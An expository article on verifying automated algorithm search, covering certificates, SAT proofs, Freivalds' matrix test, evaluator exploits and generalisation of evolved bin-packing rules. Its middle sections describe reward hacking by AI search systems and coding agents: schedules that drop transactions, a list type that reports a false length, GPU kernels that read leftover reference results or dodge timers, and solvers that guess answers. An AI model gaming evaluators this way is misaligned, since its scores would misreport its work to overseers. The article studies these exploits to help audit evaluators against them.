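Exact checks can be too slow to use in a search. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) ran into this difficulty in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* while proving that some problems, including MAX-4-CUT, are hard to solve even approximately. The input to MAX-4-CUT is a graph, a set of points called vertices with edges joining some of them. The task is to divide the vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups.

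They proved that guaranteeing more than 0.987 times the best possible number of edges is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem. The previous figure was 0.9883, and a lower figure is a stronger result because it also rules out weaker guarantees.

Such proofs rely on gadgets, small structures that translate one problem into another. A textbook gadget translates the condition "at least one of a, b and c is true" into ten simpler conditions, with the help of an extra variable d:

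- a is true; b is true; c is true; d is true
- a and b are not both true; a and c are not both true; b and c are not both true
- a is true or d is false; b is true or d is false; c is true or d is false

If the original condition holds, some choice of d satisfies seven of the ten. If it fails, no choice satisfies more than six. A reader can check all 16 combinations of true and false by hand, and should, because a small mistake can ruin the gadget. For example, if the last three conditions began "a is false", "b is false" and "c is false", then making a, b and c false and d true would satisfy seven conditions when there should be at most six.

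The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 vertices, so there are 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to sort them into four groups. A search has to score many gadgets, so Nagda and colleagues first had AlphaEvolve speed up the checker. They generated test graphs from 20 random models and scored each new version by the number of vertices it could handle in an average of one second. On 19 vertices, the final version was about 10,000 times faster than a well-optimized program that tries every grouping.

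Much of the gain for MAX-4-CUT came from branch and bound, a method that discards a whole family of groupings once it has shown that none can beat the best found so far. A mistake here could also do the most damage, because if the checker wrongly discarded the best grouping, it would underestimate how many edges a grouping can separate, and a poor gadget could appear to set a record.

Nagda and colleagues required each new version of the checker to give the right answers on the test graphs, and a separate language model had to certify that the code was correct. Either test alone let incorrect checkers through, but people who inspected the code found that the two together were enough. Some test graphs were too large for the slow program, so the expected answers for them came from earlier fast versions that had already passed. An undetected error in one version could therefore have carried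 over to the next.

The published theorems don't depend on any of these precautions, because Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets again with a brute-force program that goes through every case. If the fast checker needs one second for a gadget, a program 10,000 times slower needs nearly three hours. That is too slow for thousands of candidates but practical for the few gadgets in the proof. The language-model judge therefore only helped filter the checkers used during the search, and its opinion is not part of the evidence for the theorems.

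### Certificates

A search can also make its results easier to check by supplying a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm an answer. In another part of the study, Nagda and colleagues needed graphs that contain a large independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Finding the largest independent set in a big graph can take impractically long, so they had AlphaEvolve produce the set along with the graph. The evaluator only had to confirm that no edge joined two members of the set and test a second property of the graph that is also quick to compute. One of the resulting graphs has 163 vertices and an independent set of 74, whereas the earlier work they improved on used graphs with at most 12 vertices.

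Finding an independent set only shows that the largest one is at least that big. For some problems, a certificate can also prove that nothing better exists. Linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, are the classic example. Suppose the task is to maximize x + y when x + 2y is at most 4, 3x + y is at most 6, and neither x nor y is negative.

The point x = 8/5, y = 6/5 is allowed, since x + 2y = 20/5 = 4 and 3x + y = 30/5 = 6. Its value is 14/5. To prove that no other point does better, multiply the first limit by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, and add them:

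(2/5)(x + 2y) + (1/5)(3x + y) ≤ (2/5) × 4 + (1/5) × 6

The left side simplifies to x + y and the right side to 14/5, so x + y is at most 14/5 for every allowed point. The point (8/5, 6/5) reaches this limit. The multipliers 2/5 and 1/5 are the certificate, which a reader can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic, without knowing how anyone found the point or the multipliers.

Every linear program with a best solution has multipliers that prove the solution is optimal. Rounded multipliers can still give a valid bound. With 0.41 and 0.2, the left side becomes 1.01x + 1.02y, which is at least x + y because x and y are not negative. The bound is then 2.84, slightly weaker than 2.8. With 0.39 and 0.2, the argument fails because the left side is 0.99x + 0.98y, which can be less than x + y.

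In a circle packing, once the centres are fixed, choosing the best radii is a linear program, because each constraint limits either one radius or the sum of two. Multipliers can therefore prove that no other radii are better for those centres. They can't rule out a better packing with different centres, so Agarwal needed a much longer argument for an upper limit.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "certifying" if it outputs a certificate with every answer. However, a search can fail even when a solution would be easy to check. Nagda and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve look for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and columns, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can test a candidate very quickly, but AlphaEvolve found no such matrix.

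### Proofs that no solution exists

SAT solvers make heavy use of certificates. A SAT solver takes a formula made of clauses, each a list of alternatives such as "a or not b", and decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If such an assignment exists, the solver can output it, and a checker substitutes it into the formula. Otherwise, the solver has to supply a proof that none exists.

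Here is a small formula that no choice can satisfy:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The proof is a list of new clauses. The checker tests each one by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction. The first new clause is "a". If a were false, the first original clause would force b to be true and the second would force b to be false, so a must be true. But with a true, the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so the formula has no solution. Proofs for industrial formulas can contain millions of clauses, but the checker still applies only simple rules like this one. DRAT, a widely used proof format, also allows a proof to add some clauses that don't follow from the others, provided that they can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

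Without a proof, a negative answer can be hard to trust. The PB'26 competition, for solvers of a related type, warns on its results page that "unsatisfiable" answers are not reliable, since the only check is that no other solver found a solution. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* is stricter, requiring solvers in the 2026 main track to provide certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, including solvers that AI systems generate or tune. Several of the proof checkers listed in the SAT Competition's *Output Format* are themselves formally verified.

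Exact checking makes it much safer to let a language model rewrite a solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly modify a solver with tens of thousands of lines of code. Each new version first had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas. It then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers, where a program checked every satisfying assignment against the formula and an external program checked every DRAT proof. Only versions that passed were timed and rewarded for speed.

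Over 70 rounds, four versions failed these correctness checks and 11 crashed on some of the formulas. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. In trials without fixed rules about correctness, the models had tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable.

Producing proofs can be harder than producing answers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a language model write an entire solver for formulas that also contain equations between unknown functions. It solved 7,468 benchmark formulas, almost as many as the established solvers z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494). For formulas without a solution, Janota and Olšák also asked for proofs in the language Lean. Lean accepted 285 proofs, while nearly 3,900 attempts failed or ran out of time or memory. The researchers found no incorrect proofs, so the failures left answers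 unconfirmed but did not show that any were false.

Checking can also slow a solver down. A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered its parallel solver Mallob in the 2026 SAT Competition, along with a variant that checks proofs while it runs. The variant offered very high confidence in its results but performed much worse. Proof checking may not be the only reason, because the variant also used a different core solver.

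### Checking a matrix product at random

A check can also be useful if it has a small, known chance of missing an error. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. Rusins Freivalds found a much faster test in the 1970s. The checker picks a column vector r of n random zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes only about 3n² multiplications.

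If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, let D be the difference between the true product and C. D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of D times r is this nonzero entry times the jth entry of r, plus a sum that depends only on the other entries of r. Whatever those others are, switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the total, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

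For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a program returns 51 in place of the 50, there are four possible random columns:

| Random column r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
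| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Each repetition of the test with a new random column halves the bound on the chance of missing an error. After 20 rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion to compute the product by the textbook method.

Trying an algorithm on random inputs can easily miss a rare failure, but Freivalds' test has the same bound on the chance of accepting a wrong answer, however rare the input that produced it. The bound assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding could make the two results differ even when C is correct. The program that produces C also must not have access to the random columns in advance, or it could return a wrong matrix that passes.

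### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one answer to one input. If the first limit in the linear program above changes from 4 to 5, the point (8/5, 6/5) is still allowed but is no longer the best, because (7/5, 9/5) gives 16/5. The program that found the old solution may or may not find the new one.

Someone who checks every certificate can use an untrusted solver without accepting wrong answers, but may end up with no answer. A solver that has produced valid proofs for 400 formulas could crash on the next one or run for a month without finishing. A certificate also does not show how fast the solver is, since the same proof is valid whether it took a second or a week to find.

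## Finding the gaps in an evaluator that a search exploits

An exact check tests only the conditions written into it. If a condition is missing or the evaluator measures the wrong quantity, a candidate can score high without solving the intended problem. This is an evaluator exploit, which many researchers call reward hacking. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, because a search keeps the programs that score best, whether they are exploits or real improvements.

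### Why the highest score deserves suspicion

A score is the sum of a candidate's true merit and the evaluator's error, so picking the highest of many scores favours large errors as well as high merit. Suppose we roll one die for each candidate's merit and another for its error. The average error is 3.5, but the highest score among 300 candidates is almost certainly 12, which requires a merit of 6 and an error of 6. The winner is a good candidate, but its score overstates its merit more than a typical score does.

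Exploits do more damage than small, common scoring errors because the errors they cause are rare and very large. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator that adds 100 to its score. A search that tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. A search that tries 50,000 has a more than 99% chance, and a candidate that triggers the fault will win even if its merit is low. The same evaluator can therefore work well in small trials and fail in a long run.

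The search loop adds to the problem because it builds each batch from the highest-scoring programs so far. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate this selection and spread through the population.

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, AI agents optimized code against one set of tests while a second set was kept hidden. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the optimizations had raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden tests, and after 100 steps, 57.8% had. These numbers include overfitting, so they overstate how often the evaluator itself was at fault.

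### A schedule with one transaction

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit simple enough to follow in full. The paper compares three search methods on standard tasks, one of which is to schedule database transactions, which are units of work such as a transfer between two accounts. The program receives 100 transactions and tries to order them so that the whole set finishes as early as possible. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one more than the finishing time, so a time of 227 gives 1,000,000 / 228, or about 4,386.

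The evaluator tested each program on three sets of 100 transactions. Oved and colleagues ran every method with forty seeds, and the best programs got these results:

| Search method | Best score | Finishing time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 200 | About 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scored more than four times as much as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction from each set of 100 and leaving out the other 99. The evaluator checked only that the schedule was a reordering of the numbers it contained, not of all 100. This check rules out repeats but not omissions, so a list containing only the number 7 would pass.

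This exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds. The chance of it appearing would have been 5% in a study with one seed and about 15% with three. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run many seeds, since doing so can reveal faults in a benchmark as well as better programs.

The exploit also distorts the averages. AdaEvolve's average score over its forty seeds was 4,766, the highest of the three methods. If the two exploiting seeds each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900. That is below the averages of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229), so AdaEvolve's lead probably came entirely from the fault.

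OpenEvolve's exploit is harder to spot. Its program scheduled two of the three sets completely and dropped about 45 transactions from the other. It scored 13% higher than EvoX's, which looks like the kind of improvement researchers hope to find. Anyone who investigated only unusually high scores would have caught AdaEvolve's exploit but published OpenEvolve's result as a real improvement.

Checking that the list contains every number from 1 to 100 would stop both. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so that their scores stayed comparable with earlier work. The same missing check may therefore have inflated earlier scores on this task, and one would have to examine the schedules to find out.

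### False distances and a false length

In their study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. These loopholes arose in the grid tests described earlier and in setups that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. They also found that the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions, which a well-designed evaluator has to exclude.

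Terence Tao gives an example in a blog post on the study (reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*). The team asked for polygons in which every vertex is equally far from four other vertices. Their first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Two tight clusters of four vertices can pass such a test, because each vertex is almost equally far from all four vertices in the other cluster. Tightening the clusters brings these distances closer to equal, but the resulting polygon doesn't help solve the original problem.

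*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploits were a frequent cause of failure when eleven mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One participant said that often when they thought a search was doing well, "it was cheating." Another described a program that created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length."

This works because Python, the language of these programs, lets a programmer define new types of object and choose what standard commands do with them. The length command normally counts a list's members. For a new type, it runs the code written for that type, which might return 1,000 for a list with three members. An evaluator that scores a set by its length would then award 1,000 points.

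AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but the program changed what one of the evaluator's commands did without altering the evaluator's code. Copying the output into an ordinary list before scoring it would have prevented this.

### The GPU speedups that Sakana AI withdrew

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a search system that rewrites neural network operations as faster routines, called kernels, for graphics processors (GPUs). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speedup was 1.34 times over 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark that compares each new kernel with a reference version for correctness and speed.

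The company soon retracted the results. According to its statement, which appears in the Hackster news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and promised a revised paper, and its project page now presents only the replacement.

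*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common exploit. The evaluator runs the reference version first, and its result stays in the GPU's memory. The candidate then allocates memory for its own output but writes nothing to it. If the candidate is given the block that the reference has just used, the right answers are already there. The evaluator finds a match and records the running time of a routine that has computed nothing.

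The replacement paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), examines the faulty tasks. A new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the researchers removed the almost 90 tasks they judged to be compromised, the average fell to 1.49 times. Two of their examples show how a routine can return correct output and still have a misleading speedup.

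One task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 3, the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) become (10, 12) and (21, 24). For n × n matrices, this shortcut takes n² multiplications instead of n³, but the reference version didn't use it. The system's routine did and was 51 times faster, a real speedup that mainly reflects how inefficient the reference was.

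The other task ends with an operation called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. By mistake, the task applied softmax to lists with only one number, and the share of a single number is always 1. The slow calculations before this step therefore had no effect on the answer. The system's routine wrote the 1 directly and was 124 times faster than the reference. The routine solved the task as written, but the task wasn't a useful test of fast GPU code.

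Lange, Sun and colleagues also removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If an evaluator allows errors of 0.01, a routine that returns only zeros will pass such a task.

### Four kinds of fault

These cases involve four kinds of fault, and each needs a different repair:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The scheduling evaluator accepts a list that leaves out 99 of 100 transactions | Compare the list with the full set |
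| Wrong measurement | The speed test compares a routine with a needlessly slow reference | Use the best available reference |
| Access to expected answers | The reference result is still in memory when the candidate runs | Clear the memory, or run the candidate first |
| Ability to alter the scoring | A candidate returns a list that reports a false length | Copy the output into plain data before scoring it |

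The requirements missing from an evaluator are especially varied. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits in which a program appears to use a new GPU routine but gets its answer from the standard one. Some programs define the new routine but never call it, while others run it and ignore the result, or put it behind a condition that is never met. The output is still correct, so testing it can't detect the problem. The evaluator needs a separate test that the new routine produces the answer.

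Timing is a common source of wrong measurements. A GPU can process several queues of work at once. If the timer measures only one queue and the candidate puts its work in another, the timer stops before the work is finished. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*, which describes a system trained to write GPU code, names improper timing as one of three main types of exploit. Over 30% of the programs the system generated attempted some exploit.

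It isn't always obvious whether a candidate is an exploit. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to combine several operations into one fast routine. It combined the simple operations and left the computationally heavy one, a convolution, unchanged. The resulting program is correct and may be slightly faster, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the specification asked for. The developers chose to give no reward to any program that used the standard library's versions of these operations. A rule like this can exclude good programs, since the standard version is sometimes the best choice.

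### How to audit an evaluator

An audit looks for these faults before and during the search:

1. Write down every requirement, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and give each one its own test.
2. Feed the evaluator deliberately bad programs and confirm that it rejects them. Include some good ones, because an evaluator that is too strict will discard real improvements.
3. Treat a sudden jump in the score as a probable fault until someone has explained it.
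4. Read the winning program and look at what it produces.
5. Score the best candidates again with separately written code.
6. Keep the scoring code, the clock and the expected answers out of the candidates' reach.

The scoring formula is a good guide to which bad programs to try. The transaction score rises as the finishing time falls, so the obvious test is a program that does as little as possible. If the evaluator accepted an empty schedule and gave it a finishing time of 0, the program would score 1,000,000, 47 times the score of AdaEvolve's exploit. Other useful tests are schedules that omit one transaction, repeat one, or include one that isn't in the set.

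*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports an outside audit of KernelBench that used a language model for this step. The auditors took three generated routines for each of the simpler tasks, then asked the model to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They found that KernelBench varied the numbers in its inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. It had also accepted an incorrect routine whose parallel threads used shared results without waiting for each other.

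Jumps in score are easiest to judge when the score has a known upper limit. In the circle-packing problem, for example, the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a square with an area of 1. For a given total area, this sum is largest when all the circles are equal. If equal circles covered the whole square, each radius would be the square root of 1/(26π), or about 0.1107, so the sum can't exceed 2.88. Any program with a higher score must have exploited a fault in the evaluator.

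Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends a similar calculation for GPU code. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The H100, a widely used GPU, can do at most about 990 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the multiplication must take at least about 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen during the computation. If a routine appears to finish in 0.05 milliseconds, either the timer is wrong or the routine has skipped some of the work.

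These limits catch only large exploits. OpenEvolve's schedules would have passed any reasonable test for jumps, so someone needs to read the winning program even when its score looks plausible. The Stanford developers recommend inspecting all high-scoring programs by hand, because after they fixed the known exploits, new ones kept appearing that were often harder to detect.

Reading the code can take a long time, since AlphaEvolve's programs often run to more than a thousand lines. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mostly looked at the objects the programs produced, or at pictures of them. This is often enough to find a gap. Printing AdaEvolve's schedule would have shown a list with a single entry, and counting the entries in OpenEvolve's three schedules would have shown that transactions were missing.

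Separate scoring code catches programming mistakes in the evaluator, but it may repeat an omission in the requirements. If both scoring programs are written from a list that doesn't require every transaction to be scheduled, both will accept a schedule that leaves some out. The second author should therefore work from the original problem rather than the evaluator's list. Rescoring several of the leading candidates also helps, because a search that has found an exploit usually produces many variations of it.

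Isolation prevents candidates from reading expected answers or altering the scoring. A simple way to isolate candidates is to run each one in a separate process that receives only the input and returns only numbers or text, while a program outside that process measures the time and calculates the score. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system for GPU code that keeps the reference output away from candidates and inspects each program before running it. The system rejects programs that contain no GPU routine of their own, leave all the work to standard libraries, or modify the timing or evaluation code.

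That system's developers also instruct the model not to use exploits, but they don't rely on the instruction to prevent them. Isolation can't prevent exploits that need no access to the evaluator, such as the one AdaEvolve's scheduler used.

### Using language models as inspectors

Reading thousands of candidates by hand is impractical, so some developers give the job to language models. AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent, a model that examines the experiment before the search begins. Its instructions list exploits that the AlphaEvolve team has seen. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the agent was good at spotting common faults, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the searches. The study gives no figures for how many faults the agent found or missed, and acknowledges that the evidence for its tools is limited.

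Ishibashi and colleagues use a second agent during the search itself. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each candidate and the evaluator scores it. Another agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes the candidates it flags from the next rounds. The researchers tested this on the packing of 26 circles, with two runs for each setting:

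- With the stronger of two models writing the programs, the inspector flagged 29 of 352 candidates, or 8.2%.
- When the same model could also look up earlier attempts in a database, the inspector flagged an average of 16.6%.
- With the weaker model, it flagged none.
- Without an inspector, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion, although the true maximum is below 2.88.

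These percentages count flags, and the study doesn't report how many flagged programs were exploits or how many exploits the inspector missed. The final scores don't show a clear benefit either. After the researchers excluded all scores above 3, the best result for the stronger model without the database was 2.63599 whether or not the inspector was used. A fixed upper limit was enough to remove the enormous scores from the results, though not from the search.

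The score of 2.63599 is slightly higher than 2.635983, the sum for Agarwal's exactly checked packing. The difference could be a new record, or it could come from a small tolerance in the evaluator. If it came from the tolerance, the inspector missed a small exploit while removing the obvious ones.

Lange, Sun and colleagues do give accuracy figures for a related task, finding incorrect GPU routines before running them. Their three language-model checkers were right 82% of the time for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors. Each figure comes from only 30 routines, about half of them correct, so it could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The checkers still saved time, because 80–85% of the routines that reached the GPU were valid for the main type of task, compared with 55–70% without screening. The GPU tests made the final decision, so a routine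 that the checkers wrongly passed still had to produce the right numbers.

An inspector with this sort of accuracy can't guarantee a sound result. Suppose it catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 20% of honest programs, and that 80 of 1,000 candidates are exploits. It will catch 64 exploits and flag 184 of the 920 honest programs, so most of its flags will be false alarms. If even one of the 16 exploits it misses has an inflated score, that exploit will probably win, because the search picks the highest-scoring candidate that the inspector allows. Measuring both kinds of error requires programs that people have already classified. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark for testing methods that detect exploits.

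Asking a model to criticize its own work has had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested this with prompts that came either at random or after a large jump in the score. On GPU tasks, the share of optimizations with no real gain fell by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On a set of algorithm problems, the share did not fall consistently, and in some settings it rose.

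### Do better models exploit more?

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, because only the stronger of their two models produced any. *Kevin* reports nearly the opposite for GPU code. A small model often copied the reference version because it rarely wrote a correct routine itself and only the copies earned a reward. The developers switched to a larger model to reduce this copying, but it still left difficult operations unchanged.

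Both findings can be true. A weak model may exploit an evaluator because it can't solve the task, and a strong one may find faults that take skill to use. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that guides their own work, and later versions used fewer exploits on 38 GPU tasks. The selection process didn't measure exploits, and the researchers couldn't tell which changes caused the drop. The three studies use different tasks and definitions, so they don't support a general rule. Changing the model is a reason to repeat the audit, because the new model may find faults the old one missed.

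## Testing whether a measured improvement is real and carries over to new cases

When a search finds a program with a better average score than any earlier one, the program may still do no better on new instances, even if the evaluator has passed its audit. It may have been lucky on the instances used for scoring, or it may have overfitted, which means it relies on features that other instances lack. A gain that holds for all similar instances can also vanish on a different kind of input.

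Online bin packing is a good case to study because Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch's packing rules, and other researchers have since tried them on thousands of new lists.

### What FunSearch's packing rule does

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one of their packing rules on 20 lists of 120 items. The item sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin had a capacity of 150.

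After the search ended, the researchers tested the rule on four standard sets with the same item sizes and increasingly long lists. On the longest lists, it used 2.47% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.94% for best fit, which always chooses the fullest bin with room. The gain therefore carried over to lists longer than any in the search. Every one of their bin-packing runs also beat the baseline, so the result didn't depend on one lucky search.

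Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rule does. If any bins would have 7 units or less left after taking the item, the rule chooses among them, favouring the tightest fit. Otherwise, it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one.

This works because no item is smaller than 20. Suppose a bin has 40 units left and an item of size 25 arrives. Best fit may put the item there, which leaves 15 units that no later item can fill. The evolved rule keeps the space for an item between 33 and 40. About one item in ten is that size, so the chance that none arrives is 35% over the next 10 items but less than 1% over the next 50.

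Waiting should therefore help on long lists and hurt on short ones, and Herrmann and Pallez found that it does. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, the rule used on average 2.0% fewer bins than best fit. On lists of fewer than 90 items, best fit was better. The standard test sets start at 120 items, so they couldn't show that best fit is better on short lists.

Herrmann and Pallez then replaced the numbers 7 and 21 with two adjustable thresholds, which they tuned in a few minutes of trials on a laptop. With thresholds of 5 and 24, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than the evolved rule on the original distribution. The comparison is fair because both rules were fitted to that distribution.

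Their rule also beat the evolved rules on several other distributions, but they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the evolved rules unchanged. This shows that the simple rule is easy to adapt, but not that one version works everywhere. For example, if every item had size 1, the rule with thresholds of 5 and 24 would stop filling each bin at 126 of its 150 units and need about 19% more bins than necessary.

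### The same rules on twelve other datasets

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran ten heuristics on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Five were classical, including best fit and first fit. Three came from FunSearch and two from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a similar system.

Best fit came first overall and won on all but two datasets. The FunSearch rule described above came second. Its thresholds of 7 and 21 rarely matter when a bin holds 10,000 units, because few items leave a gap that small. With bins this large, the rule mostly behaves like first fit, which is probably why its results stayed close to those of the classical rules.

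The FunSearch rule evolved on Weibull-distributed sizes came last on all 12 datasets, including one that also had Weibull sizes but with different parameters. On average, it used 113.21% more bins than the total size of the items required, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

This would have been hard to predict from reading the code. The rule subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to explain its effect.

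Yet Sim and colleagues also confirmed the original gain. On lists of 5,000 items from the rule's training distribution, the rule's excess was 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had claimed better heuristics "on simulated data" from distributions they named, and they expected such tailored algorithms to become common in practice. Anyone with long enough lists of items from one of those distributions has good reason to use the rule trained on it.

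Herrmann and Pallez accept the gain but object to calling it a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on these particular distributions, so they argue that beating best fit on them doesn't solve an established problem. Further testing wouldn't settle this dispute because it is about how much the result matters.

Sim and colleagues also produced a clear example of overfitting, apparently by accident. They used a standard program to adjust the numbers in the evolved rules, tuning each rule on five new lists from its training distribution. Tuning raised the first FunSearch rule's excess on the longest standard lists from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is worse than best fit. The new thresholds were probably too specific to those five lists.

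Even the ranking of the rules depends on which lists are used to test them. Sim and colleagues constructed 900 lists with item sizes between 20 and 100. On each list, one heuristic beat all the others. A third FunSearch rule came within 1% of the winner on 28% of the lists it hadn't won, compared with 12% for best fit, but it ranked eighth on the 12 datasets.

### How many fresh instances a test needs

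A test on fresh instances has a margin of error that depends on their number. Suppose every instance gives a score between 0 and 1, and someone fixes the program before drawing n random instances. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average score is off by more than t:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For n = 1,000 and t = 0.043, the right side is just under 0.05. The measured average is therefore within about 0.043 of the true average with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. Halving this margin takes four times as many instances.

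A margin of 0.043 is too wide for many comparisons. If two programs differ by only 0.005, measuring one program's average to within 0.005 takes about 74,000 instances by this formula. The formula has to hold for the most variable scores possible, so a margin based on the observed variation is usually much narrower.

Running both programs on the same instances helps even more. Suppose the excess varies from list to list with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If each program gets its own 1,000 lists, the margin for the difference between them is about 0.18 points. On shared lists, a hard list raises the excess of both programs, so much of the variation cancels out. If the differences on each list have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the margin falls to about 0.03 points.

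All this assumes that the program was fixed in advance. A search chooses its program by looking at the scores, so for the search's own scores to be trustworthy, the bound has to cover every program that the search might have returned. There are 2^2000 programs of 2,000 bits, which is about 250 characters of code. The chance that at least one of their averages is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate chances:

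2^2000 × 2e^(−2nt²)

For t = 0.05, this falls to 0.05 only when n reaches about 278,000. For one fixed program, 738 instances are enough. Each bit of program length adds about 139 instances, which is one reason to prefer short programs.

FunSearch scored its rules on 20 lists or fewer, far fewer than this bound requires. But the bound describes a worst case, and a separate test after the search showed that the rules did carry over to new lists from the same distribution.

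For some families of algorithms, a much smaller sample gives the same protection. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden developed the theory in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2016). One of their examples is the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items into a limited space. A simple family of rules packs items in order of value divided by size^ρ, from highest to lowest.

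Although ρ can take infinitely many values, any two items change places in the ranking at most once as ρ increases. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so these rules produce only about 5,000 different rankings. Gupta and Roughgarden used this kind of count to bound the number of instances needed to choose a nearly optimal rule. Maria-Florina Balcan and others have extended the approach to clustering and integer programming.

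The two-threshold packing rule has only 151² = 22,801 versions if both thresholds are whole numbers from 0 to 150. Estimating every version's average score to within 0.05 takes about 2,750 instances, a hundredth of the number needed for programs of 2,000 bits. Someone who tunes the thresholds on that many instances can rely on the resulting average without a separate test, as long as future instances come from the same distribution.

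### Why a test set can't be reused freely

A holdout, the set of instances kept for the final test, loses its value if its scores influence the search, even if the search has no access to the instances themselves.

On a test of 2,120 yes-or-no questions, the bound above implies with 95% confidence that 1,000 programs fixed in advance will all score within 5 percentage points of their true accuracy. But a contestant could submit 1,000 lists of random guesses, learn each list's score, reverse all the answers in every list that scored below 50%, and then take the majority answer to each question. On average, this combined list would score about 71% on the test, although the contestant knows nothing about the questions and would get 50% on new ones.

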